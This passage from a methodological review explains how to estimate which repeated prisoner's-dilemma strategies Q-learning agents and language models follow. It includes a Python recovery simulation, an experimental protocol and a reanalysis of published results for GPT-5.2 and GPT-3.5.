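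This strategy is a poor one for a self-interested player. With R = 48, two agents using it earn an average of 36.5 points a round, while a player who always defects against such an agent alternates between 50 and 25 points, averaging 37.5. Agents can still learn the strategy if both happen to start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time. Each then receives R, which raises the value of cooperating after mutual defection. By the time the agents stop exploring, they may not have tried defecting in that situation often enough to discover that it earns more.

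The researchers also re-estimated the model without the new strategy, using only strategies that had a share of at least 5% among human players in the same treatment. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the estimated tremble rose from about 1% to 35%. Because the agents make no mistakes, a tremble this high is a clear sign that a strategy is missing from the list. But omitting a strategy doesn't always raise the tremble. With R = 32 and δ = 0.90, the tremble stayed at about 1% with the shorter list, even though the log-likelihood fell by about 630 points.

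Reading the strategy from the table becomes impractical as memory grows. An agent that remembers one round has 16 possible strategies, if we ignore its first move. With two rounds the number is 65,536, and with three it is about 18 quintillion. For these agents the researchers relied on the estimation alone, and the estimated tremble reached 17%. Since the agents never err, up to 17% of their actions contradict their assigned strategies. The estimation is therefore least accurate for the agents whose strategies are hardest to read from the table. The team's earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 has the same difficulty because a language model has no such table.

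Even a correct estimate describes only agents trained in a particular way. In the main runs, each agent had the same partner throughout, and GRIM was almost absent. In the June 2026 version of the study, Kasberger and colleagues also trained agents in groups of ten and gave each agent a new partner after every supergame, as laboratory experiments with people usually do. WShLSh disappeared and GRIM became the main cooperative strategy, so the near absence of GRIM in the main runs was not a general property of Q-learning. The agents in groups cooperated in less than 10% of rounds unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The larger groups also trained for longer, so the change of partners may not be the only cause of these differences.

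### Simulated players

Simulation is the easiest test because the analyst chooses the true shares. Running it before an experiment can also show how much noise the design can tolerate.

Strategies should be easiest to recover when subjects reveal their whole plan. In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, Anwar and Georgalos (2024) asked the subjects of their shared-project experiment what they would do in every situation they might face, so the analyst did not have to wait for play to reach the situations that distinguish one strategy from another. However, each treatment had only 32 subjects, so misclassifying one person would change a strategy's estimated share by about 3 percentage points.

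Even in such a design, noise makes each choice less useful for telling strategies apart. If two strategies prescribe different actions and the player trembles with probability ε, one choice adds on average (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε) to the log likelihood ratio in favour of the true strategy. This is 2.65 at ε = 0.05, 0.55 at ε = 0.25 and 0.08 at ε = 0.4. To provide the same evidence on average as a player who trembles 5% of the time, a player who trembles 25% of the time must make about five times as many informative choices, and one who trembles 40% of the time about 33 times as many.

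A successful simulation is weaker evidence than a successful test on real players, because simulated players usually follow listed strategies. Many of the Q-learning agents did not, and they caused most of the errors in the estimates.

### A recovery test to run first

The following Python program simulates 50 players who each play five supergames against a scripted opponent. The opponent follows the script that distinguishes all six strategies on the 2011 list from one another. The program uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm to estimate the share of players following each strategy, and repeats the simulation and estimation 200 times.

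```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

# 1 = cooperate, 0 = defect; me and opp hold the earlier actions
def allc(me, opp): return 1
def alld(me, opp): return 0
def tft(me, opp):  return opp[-1] if opp else 1
def grim(me, opp): return int(all(me) and all(opp))
def wsls(me, opp): return int(me[-1] == opp[-1]) if me else 1
def t2(me, opp):
    left = 0                          # rounds of punishment still to come
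    for o in opp:
        left = left - 1 if left else 2 * (1 - o)
    return int(left == 0)
rules = [allc, alld, tft, grim, wsls, t2]

def simulate(players, eps, games, script):
    counts = []
    for k in np.repeat(np.arange(len(rules)), players):
        f = np.zeros(len(rules))      # matches with each strategy
        for _ in range(games):
            me, opp = [], []
            for move in script:
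                wanted = [r(me, opp) for r in rules]
                act = wanted[k] if rng.random() > eps else 1 - wanted[k]
                f += (np.array(wanted) == act)
                me.append(act)
                opp.append(move)
        counts.append(f)
    return np.array(counts), games * len(script)

def estimate(f, n, steps=500):
    pi, eps = np.full(f.shape[1], 1 / f.shape[1]), 0.1
    for _ in range(steps):
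        w = np.log(pi + 1e-300) + f * np.log(1 - eps) + (n - f) * np.log(eps)
        w = np.exp(w - w.max(axis=1, keepdims=True))
        w /= w.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
        pi = w.mean(axis=0)
        eps = np.clip((w * (n - f)).sum() / (n * len(f)), 1e-6, 0.499)
    return pi, eps

players = [10, 10, 15, 10, 5, 0]      # number following each rule
script = [1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1]
runs = []
for _ in range(200):
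    f, n = simulate(players, 0.1, 5, script)
    runs.append(estimate(f, n)[0])
print(np.array(players) / sum(players))   # true shares
print(np.mean(runs, axis=0))              # average estimates
print(np.std(runs, axis=0))               # spread between runs
```

The script `[1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]` is a good way to check that the program works, because the result is predictable. The opponent never defects, so ALLC, TFT and T2 always prescribe the same action. The program must therefore give them identical shares in every run, although their true shares are 20%, 30% and 0%.

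To test the estimates from a real experiment, the analyst enters that experiment's number of players, number of supergames and actual opponent moves into the simulation. If the players faced one another, a second simulated player has to replace the scripted opponent. The simulated tremble should be at least as high as the one estimated from the real data. The analyst should also test the effect of leaving out a strategy by deleting its column from `f` before the estimation. For example, `f[:, :5]` drops T2, but some simulated players must use T2 for this test to be informative.

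The most useful simulations compare two populations that would lead to different conclusions. Suppose the real data give an estimate of 30% ALLC. The analyst can simulate one population in which 30% of players follow ALLC and another in which those players follow TFT instead. If both populations often produce an ALLC estimate near 30%, the analyst cannot tell from the experiment whether these players would keep cooperating with a defector, and should report only the combined share of ALLC and TFT.

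## Adapting the method to language models

Each student in a laboratory experiment is one player with one record of play, but an experimenter studying a language model has to decide what counts as a player. Some of the model's apparent mistakes also come from the software that records its answers. However, the experimenter can put the model in any position in the game as many times as necessary.

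### What the shares describe

The players in an estimation can be repeated runs of one model, one model under several prompts, or several models, so an estimate of 60% ALLC means something different in each case.

| What differs between the records | Meaning of "60% ALLC" | What a bootstrap should resample |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model with one prompt | The chance that a run plays like ALLC | Runs |
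| Prompts given to one model | The share of these prompts under which the model plays like ALLC | Prompts |
| Models | The share of these models that play like ALLC | Models |

In the last two cases the experimenter chose the sample, so the share partly reflects that choice. Adding three more versions of a friendly prompt would raise the share of ALLC without any change in the model.

Pooling runs from several models makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose an analyst runs four models 100 times each, and one always plays TFT while the other three never do. The estimated share of TFT is 25%. Treating the 400 runs as independent players gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 22 points because there are only four independent players. Reporting each model separately is more useful.

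Experimenters usually start each supergame with a fresh copy of the model. Anwar and Georgalos did so, and kept the number of supergames out of the model's instructions. A fresh copy has no record of which strategy the last one used, so there is no reason to assume it will use the same one. An analyst who adds up matches over seven supergames, as one would for a person, may combine four runs of ALLC and three of GRIM into one "player" with many trembles. It is safer to treat each supergame as a separate player, although each player then has only a handful of actions.

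### One random rule or several fixed ones

Two people may behave differently because they are different people, but two runs of one model with the same prompt start from the same probabilities and differ only because the software draws each word at random. An estimate of 60% ALLC and 40% TFT could therefore describe runs that each settle into one rule or the other, or a single rule that forgives each defection with a probability of about 0.6.

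Repeating the same history many times can distinguish these possibilities, but only if the history contains an earlier reaction by the model. Suppose the opponent plays C, D, C, C, D. The experimenter writes two versions of the history, one in which the model cooperates in all five rounds and one in which it defects only in round 3, its first chance to retaliate. The experimenter then asks the model for its round 6 action 100 times after each version.

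| | Cooperation in round 6 if the record shows forgiveness in round 3 | If it shows retaliation in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% ALLC and 40% TFT, both with a 6% tremble | 90% | 14% |
| One rule that forgives each defection with probability 0.59 | 59% | 59% |

Asking only about the first defection would not help, because both populations cooperate 59% of the time there.

Even a result of 90% and 14% would not show that the model has hidden types. If the prompt contains only past actions, the model's earlier reaction can affect the later one only through that record. "Some runs follow ALLC and others follow TFT" and "the model tends to repeat its earlier reaction" then describe the same behaviour. By Kuhn's theorem, a mixture of fixed strategies and a rule that randomises move by move can generate the same play if the player remembers its own past. If the software keeps the model's earlier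 reasoning in the conversation, a fixed plan can also persist through that text, since the model may have written that it would forgive.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives an idea of how many repetitions such a test needs. The experiment tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three frontier models on matching pennies, a game in which players should randomise. It collected 40 valid replies from the open-weight models for each of 12 variants of a problem, or 480 replies in total, which give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points for a probability near one half. The margin for the frontier models was about nine points, which corresponds to roughly 120 replies.

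The same experiment separates two reasons why a model may fail to randomise correctly. It may choose the wrong probability, or it may choose the right one and fail to carry it out. To tell these apart, a separate task gave models the probability to use. In strategy estimation, a model that cooperates 60% of the time after a defection may have chosen a different probability, but its play shows only the 60%.

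### Temperature is not a tremble

Most interfaces have a temperature setting that controls how random the output is. A model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit. If it answers with a single token and the preferred action's score is higher by Δ, the probability of the other action at temperature T is:

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

Lower temperatures make the less likely action rarer, but by different amounts in different positions. Suppose that at T = 1 a model defects 6% of the time after mutual cooperation and cooperates 30% of the time after only the opponent defected. At T = 0.3 these figures fall to about 0.01% and 6%. The model would look like a randomiser at the higher temperature and like a player following a firm rule with a few trembles at the lower one. Many interfaces also have a setting called top-p, which removes unlikely tokens. At a top-p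 of 0.95, the software never draws the other action if the preferred one has a probability of at least 95%.

Under the formula, temperature never changes which action is more likely in a given position, but it can have much larger effects over a whole game. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 could move the defection probability of Mixtral, an open-weight model, from 0.1 to 0.9. This probably happens because one different action early on changes the game history in the model's input for every later round. A temperature of zero makes repeated runs nearly identical, so 100 runs against the same script may provide little more information than one.

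### Answers that the software invents

Sometimes the software running a game records an action the model didn't choose. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games among seven models that they had collected in February 2026. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded these empty replies as defections, which accounted for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 decisions.

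A model that meant to cooperate every time would then match ALLD in 78% of rounds, and the estimation would classify it as a defector with a 22% tremble. Recorded cooperation among all seven models fell to 76% during the game, but among valid replies it stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The false defections also lowered the ratings of the models that had answered properly, because their ratings in this game included matches against an opponent whose moves the software had made up. Those ratings were 116 to 144 points too low, on a scale like the one used in chess.

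Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if the recorded action can be found in the model's raw reply. Analysts should leave invalid moves out of the match counts but keep them in the history, since both players saw them and may have reacted. This fix is imperfect if long reasoning is more common after a defection, because more of the missing replies would then come from the rounds that matter most. Raising the limit on reply length and running the games again is better.

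### Misread histories and comprehension checks

A model may also give a valid answer after misreading the record. To test for this, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 questions during play about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in a round, and about the history, such as what a player did in round 5 or how many points a player had so far. These models are now old, but they answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 was poor at adding up points and actions over a long history, but became nearly perfect when the prompt included running totals.

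For strategy estimation, the most important questions are about the facts a strategy depends on, such as what the opponent did last or whether anyone has defected. A model that tries to play TFT but misreads the opponent's last action one time in ten will show a 10% tremble. The same misreading would not affect a model that plays ALLC, so error rates can differ between strategies even when the model follows them equally firmly.

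Correct answers to such questions don't guarantee correct play. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed the written reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model in 250 games against five programmed opponents. In almost half of the rounds against TFT, the model ended up misidentifying its opponent. In 94.6% of those cases, it had correctly identified TFT earlier in the same reasoning. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it mistook TFT for ALLD more often and became more likely to defect than to cooperate. A repeated error of this kind looks like a strategy, so the estimation would probably classify such a model as unforgiving, even though it might have cooperated if it had recognised its opponent.

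### Separate error rates by state

All these errors can be more common after some histories than after others, so a single tremble rate is a poor fit. A simple improvement is to estimate one rate for the first round and one for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. If s stands for these five states, the likelihood of run i under strategy k becomes:

L_ik = Π_s (1 − ε_s)^(f_iks) × ε_s^(n_is − f_iks)

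Here n_is is the number of valid actions in state s, and f_iks is the number of those that match the strategy. The maximisation step of the EM algorithm sets each ε_s to the expected number of mismatches in state s divided by the number of actions in that state.

Using one average error rate for every situation can change the conclusions considerably. Suppose a model errs 2% of the time after mutual cooperation and 30% after a one-sided defection, for an average of 5%. Three informative rounds after such defections would make one strategy about 6,900 times as likely as another under the average rate, but about 13 times as likely under the correct 30% rate.

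A low average tremble rate can hide this problem because most rounds don't follow a defection. For GPT-5.2, Anwar and Georgalos estimate tremble rates of 2.4% to 3.4%, compared with 9% to 17% for the human players. In the treatment with chat before every round, the model's rate was 3.4%, and about 16% of rounds followed a defection. If all of the model's mismatches fell in those rounds, its error rate there would be 21%. The actual rate there is probably between 3.4% and 21%, and narrowing that range would require separate estimates for rounds that follow a defection and rounds that don't.

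### Reading probabilities instead of drawing actions

Some interfaces, and all open-weight models, let the experimenter see the probability of each possible next token. If the model answers immediately with one token, a single query gives its probability of cooperating in that position, which would otherwise take hundreds of repetitions to estimate. For each action, the experimenter adds up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for it, such as versions with and without a leading space, and then rescales the two totals so that they sum to one. The result can be compared directly with the cooperation probabilities of semi-grim or any other behaviour strategy.

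This shortcut fails for models that reason before they answer. Chaipat and colleagues measured the probability of defection after each sentence of the reasoning and found that it typically did not settle until 98% of the way through. A measurement taken before the reasoning starts comes before the model has made its decision. At the end, the probability is often close to zero or one, and most of the randomness is in which line of reasoning the model produced. The experimenter therefore still has to generate many complete answers and average over them.

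### Histories that never happened

Researchers can directly measure a model's behaviour after a rare event by writing that event into the prompt. The following six short histories distinguish all six strategies on the 2011 list. In each pair of letters, the model's action comes first and the opponent's second, so CD means only the opponent defected.

| Past rounds in the prompt | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | T2 | ALLD |
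|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| CC, CD | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| CC, DC | C | C | D | D | C | D |
| CD, DD | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| CD, DC | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| CD, DC, DC | C | C | D | D | C | D |

Sampling 100 replies to each of the six histories (600 in total) gives a cooperation rate for every row, with a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. These rates show how the model responds in each position, so no mixture model is needed for that. The third row is especially useful because it shows how the model acts after its own unprovoked defection. A scripted opponent cannot force a model that cooperates steadily into that position.

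Whether an invented history produces the same behaviour as real play depends on what else is in the prompt. Chaipat and colleagues gave their model a new prompt in each round, with the payoffs and a list of recent actions. In a design like this, a real and an invented history with the same actions produce identical prompts. The model has no other access to the past, so its probabilities for the next action must be the same in both cases.

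The two can differ when the conversation contains more than actions. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 also saw the chat messages that it and its partner had written, so an experimenter inventing a history for that game would have to invent those messages too. The same applies to the model's own earlier reasoning if the software keeps it in the conversation.

An experimenter can replay real games to measure how much the omitted text matters. For example, they could take 100 positions that arose after a defection, show only the actions to a fresh copy of the model, and compare its cooperation rate with the rate in the original games. If the model cooperates 50% of the time in the replays but 30% in the original games, the omitted text was affecting its choices, and the invented histories describe a different situation from the real games.

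Histories that include an action the model would hardly ever take need more care. If the history shows the model defecting without provocation, the model may treat the defection as a mistake, keep defecting for consistency, or respond as if it were being tested. The experimenter can at least check whether the answer changes when the prompt explains that the computer reversed the model's action. Invented histories also don't show how often a position comes up, so predicting a cooperation rate still requires simulated or real games.

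### Wording that changes the result

The largest problem may be that small changes to a prompt can change how a model plays. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured this in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with four models and 30 runs per condition. They gave the models a short persona describing the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and presented the same content as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied how they presented the history and whether the instructions framed the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

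| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph prompt and 23% with the bulleted-list prompt. A strategy estimated from one prompt would poorly predict how the model plays under the other.

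Part of the gap comes from two copies reacting to each other, which can turn a modest change in behaviour into a large effect. Against four fixed opponents, the same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. Two GRIM players who each defect by mistake in 2% of rounds have a 67% chance of getting through ten rounds without a defection. If the mistake rate is 10%, the chance is 12%, although both still follow GRIM. Cooperation rates therefore can't show whether a new format changed a model's strategy or only its error rate, but asking the model about the same six histories under each format would.

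In other games, too, wording affects some models' play more than others'. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had models play a bluffing game under three descriptions of the rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of relevant cases with the original description and 65% to 67% with the other two, while Claude Haiku stayed at 58% or 59%. The descriptions weren't perfectly equivalent, since only the original used the word "bluff". An earlier version of the analysis wrongly reported that the other two descriptions eliminated bluffing, because a program had turned missing data into zeros.

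### Recognising the famous game

Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so models may repeat what people say about it instead of responding to the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by removing clues one at a time. As long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated all or nearly all of the time, whatever the framing or payoffs. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two.

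This shows that the labels matter. "Cooperate" may help the model recognise the famous game, or it may influence the model because it is a word for good behaviour, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by testing every combination of named or unnamed game and loaded or neutral labels. If loaded labels raise cooperation even in an unfamiliar game, recognition is not the whole explanation.

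A prompt with neutral action labels can still influence how the model plays. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the actions Blue and Yellow and did not name the game, but told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) named the game in its prompt and suggested that the model consider tit-for-tat, always cooperating or always defecting. Such suggestions suit some research questions, but in a strategy estimation they put part of the candidate list into the model's instructions. A high share of tit-for-tat might then only show that the model followed the suggestion.

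The payoffs can also help a model recognise the game. Several of these studies use 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many textbooks. Anwar and Georgalos used 37, 30, 17 and 0, which a model is less likely to have seen. The option labels and their order should also vary between runs, because models can favour an option for its name or its place in the list.

### Memory and the stated horizon

A prompt that shows only recent rounds limits which strategies a model can follow. Chaipat and colleagues showed the last ten rounds of a thirty-round game. A GRIM player that reacts only to the opponent's defections would then cooperate again once the last defection was no longer shown. An analyst should work out what each strategy prescribes from the history the model saw.

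Including the full history in the prompt can also cause problems. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. With the full history in its prompt, it drifted back to complete cooperation after round 50, but with a ten-round history it kept defecting. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were not affected. Longer histories don't always push models towards cooperation, as the subtitle of *The Memory Curse* (2026) suggests: "How Expanded Recall Erodes Cooperative Intent in LLM Agents".

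The prompt should also state how the game ends. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* gives the total number of rounds and the current one, so a selfish player has a reason to defect at the end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games always lasted 15 rounds, but the models saw only the number of the current round. The first version of their paper described the length as random with a known upper limit, and compared the models with the prediction for a known final round. The corrected version drops that comparison because the models weren't told which round was last and so couldn't reason backward from it.

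Even a clearly stated ending may not affect how a model plays. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models played the same way in both cases, and none showed the drop in cooperation in the last round that a fixed ending should cause. The paper cites other work in which frontier models defected in the last round. An experimenter should test whether a particular model responds to the horizon before treating δ as part of its reasoning.

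### A protocol

The order of the steps matters, because an error in the prompt or the software will spoil everything after it.

1. **Define the population.** Decide whether the shares will describe runs, prompts or models. Record the exact version of the model and its settings, as Anwar and Georgalos did by using a dated version of GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort. Decide whether earlier reasoning stays in the conversation.
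2. **Write the prompt.** Use neutral labels and unusual payoffs, state the horizon, and leave out the names of the game and of any strategies. Add a persona only if it is part of the research question.
3. **Check the software.** Save every raw reply and mark failures as missing, never as a default action. Raise the token limit until empty replies are rare in every state, including those that follow a defection.
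4. **Check comprehension.** Ask about the payoffs, the last round and whether anyone has defected, using the same histories that the experiment will use.
5. **Measure responses to constructed histories.** Put the six histories to the model about 100 times each, together with the pair that tests for a single random rule. Replay some real games to see whether invented histories give the same answers.
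6. **Vary the presentation.** Repeat step 5 with at least three versions of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists changes worth trying, such as the format of the history, the order of the instructions and the form of the reply. With three versions and six histories, this takes about 1,800 replies per model.
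7. **Run a recovery simulation.** Simulate the planned number of runs with the error rates found in step 5 for each state, and with replies missing at the rate found in step 3. Include one population that follows fixed strategies and another that follows a single random rule. If the estimates look the same for both, change the design before collecting more data.
8. **Play the supergames and estimate the shares.** Use separate error rates by state, and include a strategy whose cooperation probabilities the data determine. Then check whether the estimated strategies predict the responses from step 5. If the estimate is 80% TFT but the model forgives half of all first defections in the constructed histories, either the candidate list is wrong or the model plays differently in real games.
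9. **Report the results for each model and prompt.** Give the shares with their standard errors, the error rate and number of valid actions in each state, and the number of failed replies. Publish the full prompts, and say which changes of wording altered the result and which were never tried.

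## What the method has found in language-model play

At least three published studies have estimated which strategies language models play. They cover models from 2023 to 2025, and their designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Anwar and Georgalos (2026) | Kasberger and colleagues (2023) | Fontana and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, version of December 2025 | GPT-3.5, version 0301 | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 |
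| Opponent | People | A copy of the model | A program that cooperates at random |
| Length | Random, δ = 0.8 | Always 10 rounds, but described to the model as random | 100 rounds, announced in advance |
| T, R, P, S | 37, 30, 17, 0 | 50, 32 to 48, 25, 12 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Names of the actions | A and B | A and B | Cooperate and Defect |
| Candidate strategies | The six from 2011 | A longer list, with nine strategies above 5% in some treatment | ALLC, ALLD, TFT, D-TFT, GRIM, WSLS and random play |

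### GPT-5.2 against people

GPT-5.2 played against 180 of the 234 people in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos. One group could not chat with it, another chatted once before each supergame, and a third chatted before every round. Each person played seven supergames totalling 30 rounds, so the model made between 1,620 and 2,160 decisions with each group. The table gives its estimated strategy shares in per cent, with standard errors in brackets. The last row gives the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same supergame.

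| | No chat | Chat before play | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 90 (6) | 47 (10) | 64 (10) |
| GRIM | 8 (6) | 43 (10) | 0 |
| ALLC | 0 | 5 (4) | 23 (8) |
| WSLS | 0 | 0 | 12 (8) |
| T2 | 2 (2) | 5 (4) | 0 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds after a defection | 46.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 |

Anwar and Georgalos argue that the model behaved the same way in every treatment, and that its estimated strategy changed because its human partners gave it different histories to respond to. They reject the reading these shares seem to support, that the model nearly always played tit-for-tat without chat and often switched to permanent punishment if it could chat beforehand. They point out that the shares do not change steadily with the amount of chat, and that the model opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of supergames in every treatment.

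The opening moves cannot distinguish TFT, GRIM and ALLC, because all three open with cooperation. It is also unclear why different histories would change the estimates so much. If the model had followed TFT in every treatment, a shortage of defections would have made the estimates less precise but would not have pushed them towards GRIM in particular. The difference between the GRIM shares of 8% and 43% is about three times its standard error.

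Different histories can shift the estimates systematically if the model's real rule is missing from the candidate list. A rule that forgives some defections but not others could look like GRIM with one set of partners and ALLC with another. The 2011 list leaves out rules such as TF2T, so this could easily have happened. Anwar and Georgalos may be right that the model did not change its strategy, but if so, none of the six strategies describes it well.

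### How much evidence the defections provide

Only rounds after a defection can separate the five strategies that start by cooperating. GPT-5.2 made about 750 decisions after a defection without chat, 340 with chat before play and 260 with chat every round. The estimate for play without chat therefore has the most evidence behind it. (When people chatted with each other instead of the model, 28.5% of rounds came after a defection.)

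In the last three supergames the shares were lower still, at 33.3%, 13.1% and 14.8%. Analysts of human play often drop the early supergames, when subjects are still learning, but Anwar and Georgalos used all seven. GPT-5.2 started every supergame with no memory of the earlier ones, so dropping the early ones would have removed much of the evidence about the model without any benefit.

Even these counts overstate the evidence for TFT over GRIM, because the two strategies differ only when a partner who has defected goes back to cooperating. Without chat, an estimated 40% of the human players followed ALLD and another 40% followed GRIM, and neither type goes back to cooperating except by mistake. So the estimate of 90% TFT must rest largely on the remaining players and on mistakes, which were common, with an estimated tremble of 16.5% for people in this treatment.

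Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in 59–66% of cases it kept punishing until the supergame ended. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with earlier findings that GPT-4 was unforgiving. But a tit-for-tat player would also punish until the end if its partner never cooperated again, so the length of a punishment shows how forgiving a player is only if the partner has gone back to cooperating.

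The estimated tremble probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the standard errors assume the same error rate after every history. With chat before play, the model's tremble was 2.4%, so a single informative round makes one strategy about 41 times as likely as another. If all of the model's mismatches came after a defection, that ratio would be less than 6.

A smaller problem is that the published table marks several shares of zero as significantly different from zero. This happens because their standard errors also round to zero.

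### The rules that GPT-5.2 announced

The chat is a second source of evidence about the model's strategy. Anwar and Georgalos sorted every message by the rule it contained, if any, using a program they had checked against their own reading of 386 messages or message groups. Before play, GPT-5.2 nearly always gave a rule for how it would respond to its partner, while people gave a rule in only 21% of cases.

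| Rule in GPT-5.2's messages | Chat before play | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 51% | 51% |
| GRIM | 17% | 2% |
| Conditional, with no clear length of punishment | 28% | 26% |
| ALLC | 1% | 1% |
| No identifiable rule | 2% | 20% |

The model threatened permanent punishment in about one in six of its messages before play, but almost never when it could chat every round. The estimated share of GRIM was 43% in the first case and 0% in the second. Another possible explanation for the change in the estimates is that the model may have announced that it would never forgive a defection and then played accordingly. Someone who can talk only once has to set out a plan for the whole supergame, and the model could see that conversation when it made its later decisions.

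With chat before play, the announced strategy shares are close to the estimated shares if most of the threats of unclear length were meant to be permanent. GRIM and the unclear threats together make up 45% of the announcements, compared with an estimated GRIM share of 43%, and TFT makes up 51%, compared with an estimated 47%. The program may have undercounted GRIM, since it put six of the 18 GRIM statements in the test messages in the unclear category. But nobody has established what the other unclear threats meant, so the close match could be a coincidence.

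An experimenter could test this explanation by showing GPT-5.2 the same history of actions with a TFT announcement, a GRIM announcement or no announcement. If the model forgives less after announcing GRIM, the chat changed its strategy, and the different histories would not fully explain the different estimates.

The model's announcements match its estimated strategies less closely when there is chat every round. It almost never promised to cooperate unconditionally, yet the estimated share of ALLC (always cooperate) is 23%. Some of that share may come from supergames in which nobody defected, and some from defections that the model threatened to punish but didn't.

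A result that the paper presents as a finding about people is evidence for the second possibility. In the treatment with chat every round, there were 108 cases in which one player made a threat just after the other had defected, and the player who made the threat went on to defect in only half of them. The paper's abstract says that participants carried out their threats about half the time. But people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in this treatment, and GPT-5.2 made the rest. So the model made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases, and it went on to defect in between 43% and 57% of those.

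The model may not have been bluffing. After a defection, a player may say that it will cooperate this time but punish the next defection. If it then cooperates, the analysis would count an unfulfilled threat, although the player did what it said it would. This strategy is also lenient in a way that the candidate list leaves out.

### GPT-3.5 against copies of itself

The experiment by Kasberger and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the only one of the three that systematically varied the payoffs and the continuation probability. For each of 12 combinations of R and δ, they ran 250 conversations between two copies of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. The copies had to answer control questions before playing. The instructions, given in *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), told each copy to maximise its own total payoff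 and said that the other player was an AI with the same goal. The researchers repeated the goal and the value of δ in every round.

The next table gives the results as percentages, averaged over the three values of R. The human cooperation rates come from laboratory experiments with the same payoffs, some of which the researchers ran themselves.

| δ | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | GRIM | WSLS and its longer versions | T2 and 2TFT | Cooperation, GPT-3.5 | Cooperation, people |
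|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 | 5 | 23 | 16 | 25 | 6 | 78 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 16 | 37 | 3 | 78 | 49 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 6 | 21 | 26 | 22 | 6 | 81 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 5 | 79 | 76 |

People cooperated much more when the future mattered more, but GPT-3.5's cooperation hardly changed. According to a regression in the appendix, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 would increase the model's cooperation by about 2 percentage points, and raising R from 32 to 48 would increase it by about 3. Neither effect is statistically significant. The contrast is greatest when R is 32 and δ is 0.5, and a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. In this treatment, ALLD had an estimated share of 92% among the human subjects of the 2011 experiment and 5% among copies of GPT-3.5.

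The estimated shares of single strategies vary a lot between treatments, with no clear pattern. For example, when δ is 0.5, the share of GRIM is 4.5% if R is 32 and 22.3% if R is 40. Much of this variation is probably noise. The paper marks the second figure as significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. If this is an ordinary test against zero, the standard error must be between about 9 and 11 percentage points. With 250 players whose strategies were known for certain, it would be less than 3 points. The estimation evidently could not separate the strategies well with these data.

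The separate shares of TFT, 2TFT, T2, GRIM and the versions of WSLS probably vary because these strategies differ mainly in how they end a punishment. Their combined share is much steadier, averaging 70%, 73%, 74% and 71% at the four values of δ. The safest conclusion is that about seven in ten copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated until the other player defected and then retaliated, but how quickly they forgave is much less certain.

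WSLS and its longer versions had an average share of 26% for GPT-3.5, although experiments with people rarely find them. Kasberger and colleagues note that this makes the model look more like their Q-learning agents, while its use of GRIM is closer to human behaviour. No lenient strategy reached 5% for the model in any treatment, whereas TF2T, which is lenient, had a share of 11–21% among the study's human participants at high values of δ.

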